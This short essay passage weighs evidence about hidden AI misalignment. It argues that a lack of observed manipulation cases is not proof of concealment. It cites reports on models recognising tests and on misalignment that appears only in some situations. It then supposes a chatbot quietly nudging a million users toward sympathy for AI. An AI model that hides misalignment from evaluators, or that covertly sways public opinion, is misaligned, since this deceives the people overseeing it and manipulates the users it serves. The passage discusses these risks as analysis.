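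It would be a mistake to treat the lack of such cases as a sign that they exist, because a model that never manipulated anyone would also produce none. If we took their absence as proof of skill at hiding them, no amount of good behaviour could count in a model's favour. There are also some independent reasons to doubt that today's models are hiding a great deal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice, partly because of experience with earlier models and with training designed to produce misaligned ones. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment that appears only in particular situations may be harder to find.

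OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. This warning applies especially to influence over public debate. A computer break-in leaves traces that the computer's owner can inspect. But if a chatbot made a million people slightly more sympathetic to AI, each of them would have had an ordinary conversation, and no single transcript would need to contain anything false.
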